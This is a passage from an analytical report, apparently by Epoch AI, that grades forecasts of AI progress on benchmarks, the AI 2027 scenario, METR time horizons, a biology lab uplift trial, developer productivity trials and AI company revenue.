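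The 82% result is slightly uncertain because Anthropic ran only 39 of Cybench's 40 puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39. If the missing puzzle counted as a failure, the score would be 80% and the error +18 points.

Respondents expected rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified because coding tasks suit models trained to reason at length before answering, and because companies work hard to raise a score they advertise. Some added that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb, and forecast a score near 90%. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly correct and finds it slightly puzzling that the top score stopped at 80.9%. In its own tests, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model, which suggests that other systems could solve perhaps a third of the problems the record-holder missed. Epoch AI suspects that chance may have contributed and does not think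 forecasters as a whole should change their views much.

The starting score may have pushed these forecasts up, as it pushed the Cybench forecasts down. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 in December 2024, and some respondents reasoned from that number. Binksmith and colleagues did not count it because o3 had five attempts at each problem and only the best was scored. Programmers at work don't have hidden tests to show them which of five patches is best. Under the survey's rules, the record was 62% at the end of December and about 70% in May. Some other respondents started from the 55% in the original survey text, which should have lowered their forecasts, so the size of the overall effect is unclear.

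Forecasts for OSWorld depended on what people thought made the tasks difficult. Those with high forecasts thought the difficulties were mostly engineering problems that companies would solve with time and effort. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks required understanding images of the screen, which was hard for language models. Epoch AI thinks the low forecasters overstated this obstacle, because a model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. Probably few respondents knew this when they answered. The final result of 72.6% was almost the same as the 72.4% the computer science students had scored.

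RE-Bench had the most accurate agentic forecast, although several people forecast impossible scores, above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects they had not considered the maximum. Many of those who forecast below 0.9 wrote that they were guessing. A smaller crowd of 16 forecasters did worse on the same question. Their estimate on Metaculus' *Best normalized RE-Bench score at end of 2025* (2024) was 0.933, which is 0.20 below the result.

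### Individual forecasters

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI timelines, registered her survey answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and finished third. She later wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she underestimated. Her benchmark errors fit the usual contrast, in which forecasters underestimate progress on exams and overestimate it on agentic tasks. But her revenue forecast was far too low, and she described her record as the reverse of the common view that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate real-world usefulness.

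Her FrontierMath error should not count for much, because almost everyone who answered before o3 was too low on that benchmark, and a forecast made ten days later would have started from a very different number. Her agentic errors are harder to dismiss, because the median respondent was either close or too low on three of the four agentic benchmarks. She seems to have expected faster progress than the crowd.

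Staff at the AI Futures Project also did well, and some of them overpredicted agentic progress too. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of them. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Vollmer did worst relative to other forecasters on SWE-bench Verified, where his forecast was too high, and the other two forecast too high on RE-Bench. They gained most on Cybench, where the crowd's forecast was too low. Staff chose whether to reveal their names, so the list may leave out weaker results.

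Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Those who expected it later were very slightly more accurate. We therefore can't use a year of benchmark scores to judge views about how soon AI will transform the world, at least with this much noise. A person may expect slow change because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly, or because they think high scores won't mean much.

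### How the AI 2027 authors graded their scenario

Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027, and it includes numerical predictions that readers can check along the way. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares those predictions with events up to the end of 2025.

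The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was the clearest miss. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, an error of −10.5 points, or −0.66 in log-odds. The record was still below 85% at the end of the year, so progress was at least six months behind the forecast. The scenario started from 72%, presumably o3's best-of-five result. A fairer starting point of about 70% might have lowered the forecast by a couple of points, far less than the error.

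The authors summarise their record with a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took to reach it

In the scenario, for example, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, or at roughly 0.33 times the predicted pace.

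The authors estimate that overall progress has run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's 2027 events were set 21 to 33 months after publication. If the pace holds, dividing by 0.65 puts them 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so their adjusted dates are later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

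The 65% figure depends a good deal on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned computing power, most of which grew about as expected. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, which gives 58% to 66%. Their choice is reasonable, since uncertainty about AI timelines is mostly about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. Still, a reader interested in the whole list could fairly say that progress ran at about four fifths of the scenario's pace.

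The low score in one category also reflects a later revision to its starting estimate. The scenario estimated how much AI speeds up AI research, and its figure for early 2025 was too high. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that METR had not yet published a trial of AI coding tools when the scenario came out. The project's estimate for late 2025 ended up about where it had originally put early 2025. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a commenter who is apparently one of the scenario's authors put the resulting pace at 17% and attributed it mostly to the revised starting level. The speed-up could have grown quickly during 2025 and still received this grade.

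The overall 65% is of limited use for judging forecasts of agentic benchmarks because it combines test scores with company valuations, computing power and estimates of productivity. Only two of its components, SWE-bench Verified and METR's time horizon, measure how well models carry out long tasks.

AI 2027 overestimated growth in the time horizon by one comparison and slightly underestimated it by another. Its published graph showed how the 80% time horizon for coding tasks would grow. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve, so nine months of real progress covered about six months of it. But the curve contained an error. The forecasters then compared actual progress with a central path from their April 2025 model, selected from the paths in which AI could replace the best human programmers by March 2027. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as this corrected path.

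The fair grade for the published forecast is 0.66, because readers in April 2025 saw the faster curve. The 1.04 is more informative about whether the authors' model was any good, although they calculated this comparison after the results were in. Their newer model would have scored between the two. Together, these grades do not establish that people who know AI well overestimate the growth of time horizons.

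AI 2027 also described a faster future than its authors thought most likely, so some delay relative to the scenario is to be expected. Lifland, who helped write it, at one point had a median of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence, several years later than in the scenario. The SWE-bench miss is more informative because that forecast looked only a few months ahead, and a fast scenario and a central forecast should not differ much over so short a period.

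*Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post, gives a more favourable outside assessment. It concluded that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, an error of about −1 month. One of the scores it relied on, which was higher than the scenario had projected, came from Agent S3, a computer-operating system that uses GPT-5 and chooses among ten attempts. However, the post used OSWorld-Verified, while AI 2027 had referred to the original OSWorld. The author considers the two interchangeable for this purpose. Even on a generous reading, the scenario was a few weeks early on one agentic benchmark and more than six months early on another.

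### Extending the trend with a formula

Some forecasts come from statistical models, which reduces the influence of a forecaster's mood or reputation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) forecasts scores on agentic benchmarks this way. It first compared six methods by testing how well each would have predicted results for 38 existing language models. The method it then used for agents predicts a future model's Elo rating from its release date, and then predicts the benchmark score from that rating. An Elo rating is a chess-style score based on people's preferences between model answers.

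Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the beginning of 2026. The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the error was −6.1 points, or −0.46 in log-odds. They had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because the method did not account for recent gains from letting models think for longer, but this forecast was too high. They also predicted 54% for general-purpose agents with little effort spent on improving their performance, but that forecast is harder to grade because it depends on what counts as little effort.

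The formula's forecast of 87% is almost the same as the survey's median of 88%. Because the formula doesn't use opinions about AI, human enthusiasm is less likely to explain the survey's error on SWE-bench Verified. Both forecasts extended a period of fast growth, but growth slowed as the score approached the top of the scale. The two forecasts are far from independent evidence of a bias, because they were made within a few months of each other and predicted the same benchmark result.

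In cybersecurity, by contrast, extrapolation underestimated progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that newer models exceeded the revised trend too.

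A doubling time of 8 months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, while the other estimate, 4.7 months, multiplies it by about 5.9. If the second estimate was correct, anyone who planned on the first would have underestimated task length by a factor of about two after one year, and by more given how the newest models did. Both estimates describe past growth, but people commonly extend doubling times into forecasts.

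AI did better than expected on Cybench and the institute's tasks, which both involve hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts from the survey, the scenario and the formula were all too high. All of these are agentic tasks with automatic scoring, so the agentic format alone can't explain the difference.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Forecasts of time horizons for the end of 2026 vary very widely. They cannot be fully scored until the year ends, but early results are already evidence against some of them.

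| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Success rate | Time horizon | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel, median | 80% | About 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May |
| Path matching AI 2027's speed | 80% | About 3 working weeks | As above |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 50% | More than 100 hours | As above |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported the LEAP figures in June 2026. To reach the median forecast, the best model needed to gain only 18 minutes, or about 10%, in the remaining seven months. The forecast will end up too low unless progress nearly stops. Even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would be about 6 hours at the end of the year.

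The path that matches AI 2027 is likely to be too high, the opposite of the expert panel's error on the same measure in the same year. It reaches a horizon of three working weeks by December. That is about 120 hours, nearly 40 times the value in May, and would take more than five doublings, or one about every six weeks. In a newer model by the same authors, a path as fast as AI 2027 is even steeper, reaching a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026.

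Cotra made her forecast on 14 January, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 suggested a little under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. By March, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

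Cotra raised her forecast because of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours in February. After that, the horizon needed to double only once in ten months to reach her original median. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly three and a half months. At that rate, 12 hours in February would become almost 90 by the end of December, close to Cotra's new guess of more than 100. The Redwood Research author was also surprised by how good the new coding models were, and again by their successors.

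These horizon estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubted that her colleagues could build enough long tasks to measure the year's later models. If they can't, her January forecast could be too low without any official result showing it.

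Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, two in each of five areas. In each area, she gave one task about an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a harder one about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the forecasts' status on 13 August.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
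| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

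Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but comparing her stated probabilities with the results so far suggests a smaller error. She expected about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones to be done by December. By mid-August, two or three of the easier tasks were done, and it was debatable whether the harder mathematics task was. With more than four months left, that is compatible with forecasts that were about right, or with modest underprediction if several more tasks are completed before the end of the year.

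The differences between areas are more suggestive. AI progress in mathematics was far ahead of Cotra's expectations, while progress in planning a party or a wedding was roughly on track. Several AI systems had perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, but she knew of no wedding that AI had planned from start to finish. She thinks unreliability and poor judgment would cause real trouble in a project that large. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. She graded them herself, with help from two AI models that sometimes disagreed with each other.

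The AI 2027 team's forecasts moved later during 2025, as progress fell behind the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier, partly because of METR's revised task suite and results from newer models such as Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A later update from the project shortened the timelines slightly further. A fixed correction for overprediction, estimated from the 2025 grading, would therefore have moved these forecasts in the wrong direction within a few months.

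AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The survey closed on 25 January, before METR had measured Opus 4.6. The results at the end of December will be the first test of whether a similar crowd forecasts agentic tasks better after learning how it did on the 2025 benchmarks.

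## How accurate were forecasts of AI's effects in laboratories and workplaces?

In biology, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on an exam and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Forecasts about workplaces have also been both too high and too low. Software developers in a 2025 trial worked more slowly with AI, although they and two groups of experts had predicted large time savings. But by the end of that year, three leading AI companies were bringing in revenue at almost twice the rate forecasters had expected.

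### The virology test

The exam forecast comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated when AI would reach various levels of ability and how reaching each level would change that risk.

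One of these levels used the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. Respondents forecast when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists, and the median answer was after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the best team by April 2025, months after the survey. Counting to the end of 2030, the error is at least +68 months, larger than the LEAP panel's error on LiveCodeBench Pro.

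The paper counts the threshold as crossed, although matching a team is slightly less than outperforming it. Later models have kept a wide lead over individual experts. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam answered 52% of the text-only questions correctly, compared with an expert reference of 21.1%, and tied for third among 13 models.

As with Cybench, some of this error probably came from misjudging conditions at the time of the survey rather than the speed of progress. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured the virologists' performance only after the survey, so respondents had to guess how well the virologists would do. They may also not have known how well existing models did. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024.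 By that October, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked in the 75th percentile of virologists. A forecaster who knew this would probably have chosen an earlier date for beating the best team.

With forecasts of dates, underprediction also tends to be detected first. If AI reaches a level before the forecast date, graders can record the error immediately, but they can't show that a forecast of 2035 was too early until 2035 has passed. Most experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks AI has probably already reached one other level, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The remaining forecasts could still prove too early.

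### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The institute later asked a similar mix of people about the 2025 laboratory trial, in which 153 novices worked with or without AI. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gave the AI group leading models with their safety classifiers switched off. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came in. They predicted what share of the novices in each group would complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

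| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Error for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | −21.8 points (−1.91 in log-odds) |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | −10.8 points (−1.25) |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | −34.8 points (−2.50) |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. In log-odds, the AI group's overall error was almost the same size as Hypermind's error on MATH, but in the opposite direction.

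Only four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, and chance can't plausibly explain forecast errors this large. If the true success rate had been 27%, four or fewer people would succeed in about one in a million such trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen in fewer than one in 200. Dropouts don't explain the errors either. In the AI group, 64 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and even if all four successes were among them, their success rate would be only 6.3%.

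Forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much AI would help them. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. If forecasters had known that 6.6% of the internet group would succeed and had applied the same multiple, they would have predicted about 15% for the AI group, which would have been 10 percentage points too high instead of 22. More than half of the error therefore came from underestimating how hard the tasks were for novices.

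Hong and colleagues made the same mistake when they planned the size of the trial, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. They had consulted experts and run pilot tests, yet their figure for the AI group was almost the same as the virologists' forecast.

Requiring success on three tasks makes a forecast very sensitive to the hardest ones. If the tasks were independent, a novice with a 65% chance of completing each would have a 27% chance of completing all three. More than 65% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, but fewer than one in five succeeded at either of the other tasks. Hong and colleagues were also surprised by how well novices grew cells without AI, since people traditionally learn the task from a mentor and they had expected it to be difficult. The trial's designers therefore overestimated novices' success at some laboratory skills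 while underestimating it at growing cells.

Superforecasters came closest to the success rates, though the evidence that they forecast better than the experts is weak. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between groups at the 5% level. The result closest to significance was the virologists' high forecast for the AI group (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues resampled the respondents many times, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. When the researchers ranked individuals on 12 questions with known answers, the top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

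### How much did AI help the novices?

The trial provides much better evidence of how often novices succeed than of how much AI helps them. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The median forecasts implied an odds ratio of about 2.7, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of that size.

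The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

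The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The largest difference was in growing cells (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of the other group, and that difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

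Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis they had planned.

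For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a multiple of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The forecast multiple of 2.25 is just inside that interval. Compared with the trial results, the forecast uplift therefore looks only somewhat too high, although the forecast success rates look very wrong.

Which group looks most accurate depends on whether the forecasts compared are of success rates or of AI's effect on them. Virologists made the largest errors on success rates, but their medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, very close to the model's estimate. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individual respondents believed, and the trial's estimate is too imprecise to establish which group was closer. Still, someone can know little about how well novices perform and have a good idea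 of how much AI would change their performance.

Between the second and eighth weeks, novices who used AI became less confident that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### What forecasters expected after the trial

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the results. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated with 2026 models and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI has outpaced most near-term forecasts on benchmarks and wonder whether it will outpace these forecasts too.

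Forecasters lowered their collective estimate from 27% to 7% after one small trial, and they could easily have overcorrected. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, yet the middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, a range of about one participant in a group that size. Forecasters also expected a year of better models and more practice with them to make little difference, which may turn out to be right.

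Respondents changed their estimates of catastrophic risk much less. They forecast the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

The 0.3% estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier virology test forecast. In that study, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the test. By the time of the trial survey, o3 had done so, but the median estimate was still 0.3%. The surveys had different samples and slightly different definitions, so the experts weren't necessarily inconsistent, but the results are a reason for caution about forecasts of how much a benchmark result will change people's minds.

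Few trials like this exist to check such forecasts against. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies released four leading models while it was running. Righetti considers the trial informative partly because the forecasts were made beforehand and most of them were wrong. He also cautions that a trial can underestimate what AI makes possible outside it, for example because participants are slow to learn how to use the models well.

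### Biology tasks on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts with internet access on three of the four sets the experts had attempted.

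The lower end of that interval is just above 2.62, the upper end of the interval for a typical task in the laboratory trial. The two are not strictly comparable, because one study scored answers and the other scored finished laboratory work, with different people and models. Still, the gap shows that a forecaster could go badly wrong by applying a result from one setting to the other. Someone who knew the exact success rate of the laboratory trial's internet group (6.6%) and multiplied it by 4.16 would have predicted 27.5% for the AI group, which is almost the same as the actual median forecast and about as far from the true result.

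The models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were helping. A model's benchmark score would therefore have overestimated how well people did when using it, even though the problems were exam-like and involved no laboratory work. The models' safeguards were not the main obstacle, since 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them.

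Another forecast about biological uplift was too low. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much models could help people with only basic training. The evidence for this is limited, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. OpenAI can also change the rating on its own judgement, without a laboratory trial, so this result does not directly contradict Active Site's.

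### Software developers

In software, the best-known practical forecasts concern a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the tasks took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

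Before each coin flip, the developer estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the trial's overall result, after giving them details of its design and the projects involved. The effect was the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| Forecast or estimate | Change in time (S) | Minutes for a task that takes 100 without AI |
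|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Machine learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Economists | −39% | 61 |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 80 |
| Result | +19% | 119 |

The tasks took 1.6 times as long as the developers' forecast implied, and almost twice as long as either group of experts predicted. All three forecasts greatly overestimated AI's usefulness, predicting that it would shorten the tasks when it lengthened them. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so even the smallest slowdown in that range was far from all three forecasts.

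METR gave the experts a small financial incentive to think carefully. It offered up to $50 for an accurate answer and deducted an amount that grew with the square of the error. The economists' average forecast would have earned about $18, compared with almost $49 for a forecast of no effect.

Published studies also made large time savings look plausible. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster, but on artificial tasks, one of which was building a very basic web server. The experts' forecasts fall between those two results, so the experts may have reasoned sensibly from evidence that did not apply to experienced people working on familiar code.

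After the study, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. This error is harder to excuse than a mistaken forecast, because they had done the work themselves. Unlike the laboratory novices, they did not become noticeably more sceptical with experience. Users' own reports are among the easiest evidence to collect about AI's effects at work, but they can't correct the bias in forecasts if they share it.

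### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One described leaving out work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The study therefore missed the developers and tasks that people expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made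 recruitment harder.

Newer tools also make it difficult to tell how long a task took, because developers who run several AI agents at once may work on something else while they wait. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that recent models appear to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect reliably.

If METR is right, the developers' original forecast may have been early rather than permanently wrong. Their predicted saving of 24% is well inside the later interval for the returning group, while the experts' predictions of 38% and 39% are at its edge or just outside it. All of these forecasts were still too high for the original trial. But an organisation that corrected for the 2025 error by assuming AI would keep slowing developers down would probably have been wrong by early 2026.

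Developers also seem to have some ability to predict which tasks AI will speed up, even if they estimate the size of the speedup poorly. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the independent analyst TFD (2026), estimated that AI saved 6% of time overall in the second trial and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted much larger savings than usual. This analysis has the same problems as the trial, because the tasks that developers expected AI to speed up most may never have entered the data.

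### Company revenue

The clearest underprediction of a practical outcome was for AI companies' revenue. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much.

Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. The survey listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion in total. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion gives almost $22 billion, which would have closed about two fifths of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue.

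Epoch AI makes a smaller correction. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Most of the error remains on either calculation, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected starting point and few people expected that much growth.

A second possible explanation is that respondents misread the question and forecast total revenue for the year instead of annualised revenue. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the year's total. If annualised revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the total for 2025 would have been about $15.4 billion, close to the median forecast of $16 billion.

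This is probably a coincidence. Epoch AI examined the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and 22 were too vague to classify. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, notes that the starting figure was itself annualised. Anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have produced an annualised forecast, whatever they thought the term meant. Most of the error therefore seems real, although the vague explanations leave some doubt about its size.

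Respondents to the same survey also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The result was about 0.6%, up only slightly from around 0.4% a year earlier. Although these respondents expected AI to matter a great deal, they underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

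### Three different targets

Revenue, productivity and task success can change independently, so an accurate forecast of one may be a poor basis for predicting another. Task success is the share of attempts that meet a standard, such as the share of novices who produced a virus. It depends on the difficulty of the work and the person's skill as well as on AI. In the laboratory trial, forecasters could have been right about AI's contribution and still predicted too high a success rate because they overestimated the novices' skill.

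Productivity is how much work people get done in a given time. Becker and colleagues measured how long developers took to finish tasks they had defined in advance, because counts of output can mislead. Developers using AI might write more lines of code because the code is wordier, or complete more tasks because they divide the same work into smaller pieces. Time per task can also mislead, because a developer who supervises three agents may take longer over each task but finish more of them in a day.

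Revenue depends on how many customers a company has and how much each one pays. A company that tripled its customers and raised average spending per customer by 60% would have 4.8 times the revenue, even if AI saved each customer the same amount of time as before. Productivity can also rise without much revenue if competition pushes prices down.

Epoch AI suggests that the 2025 revenue figures may mean AI is becoming useful faster than even people who expect rapid progress had predicted. Rising sales are some evidence of this, since companies are unlikely to keep paying for tools that don't help them. But customers pay for the benefit they think they are getting. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so they would have had reason to keep paying for it.

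## Does the kind of task explain the difference in forecast error?

The kind of task explains less of the difference than the best-known misses suggest. Most of the largest underpredictions on exams came from crowds and superforecasters in 2021 and 2022. Most of the graded forecasts of agentic benchmarks came in late 2024 and 2025, from people who expected fast progress. Comparing the two sets therefore mixes the effect of the task with the effects of who made the forecasts and when.

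### Different forecasters at different times

| Forecasters | Exam-style tests | Agentic tasks | Practical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind and Metaculus crowds, 2021–22 | Mostly too low | No graded forecasts | No graded forecasts |
| Tournament experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Mostly too low | No graded forecasts | No graded forecasts |
| AI Digest respondents, 2024–25 | About right | Two too low, one too high, one about right | Revenue too low |
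| LEAP panel, 2025–26 | Too low | Probably too low | No graded forecasts |
| Biology experts and generalists, two surveys | Too low | No graded forecasts | Too high |

Only the last three rows compare tasks with roughly the same forecasters, and their results differ. The LEAP panel's forecasts were too low for LiveCodeBench Pro and probably for time horizons too, which looks more like general caution about AI than a particular problem with exams. The AI Digest respondents underestimated agentic progress on average and got their one exam-style benchmark right. The biology forecasts fit the usual contrast best, since similar groups underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated its help in the laboratory. But the laboratory task was hands-on work by novices, so we can't infer much from it about agentic benchmarks, where the model works alone on a computer.

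Forecasts for the same task can differ greatly depending on who makes them. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, superforecasters expected 16% of the novices with AI to succeed in the laboratory trial, while virologists expected 40%. The virologists' overprediction was more than three times as large as the superforecasters'.

The time span matters too. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd's forecast for MATH was too high for the following year and too low for 2025, so the error changed direction when only the time span differed. This complicates the biology comparison, because the virology forecast was for more than five years ahead, while the laboratory forecast was for a trial whose results were only months away.

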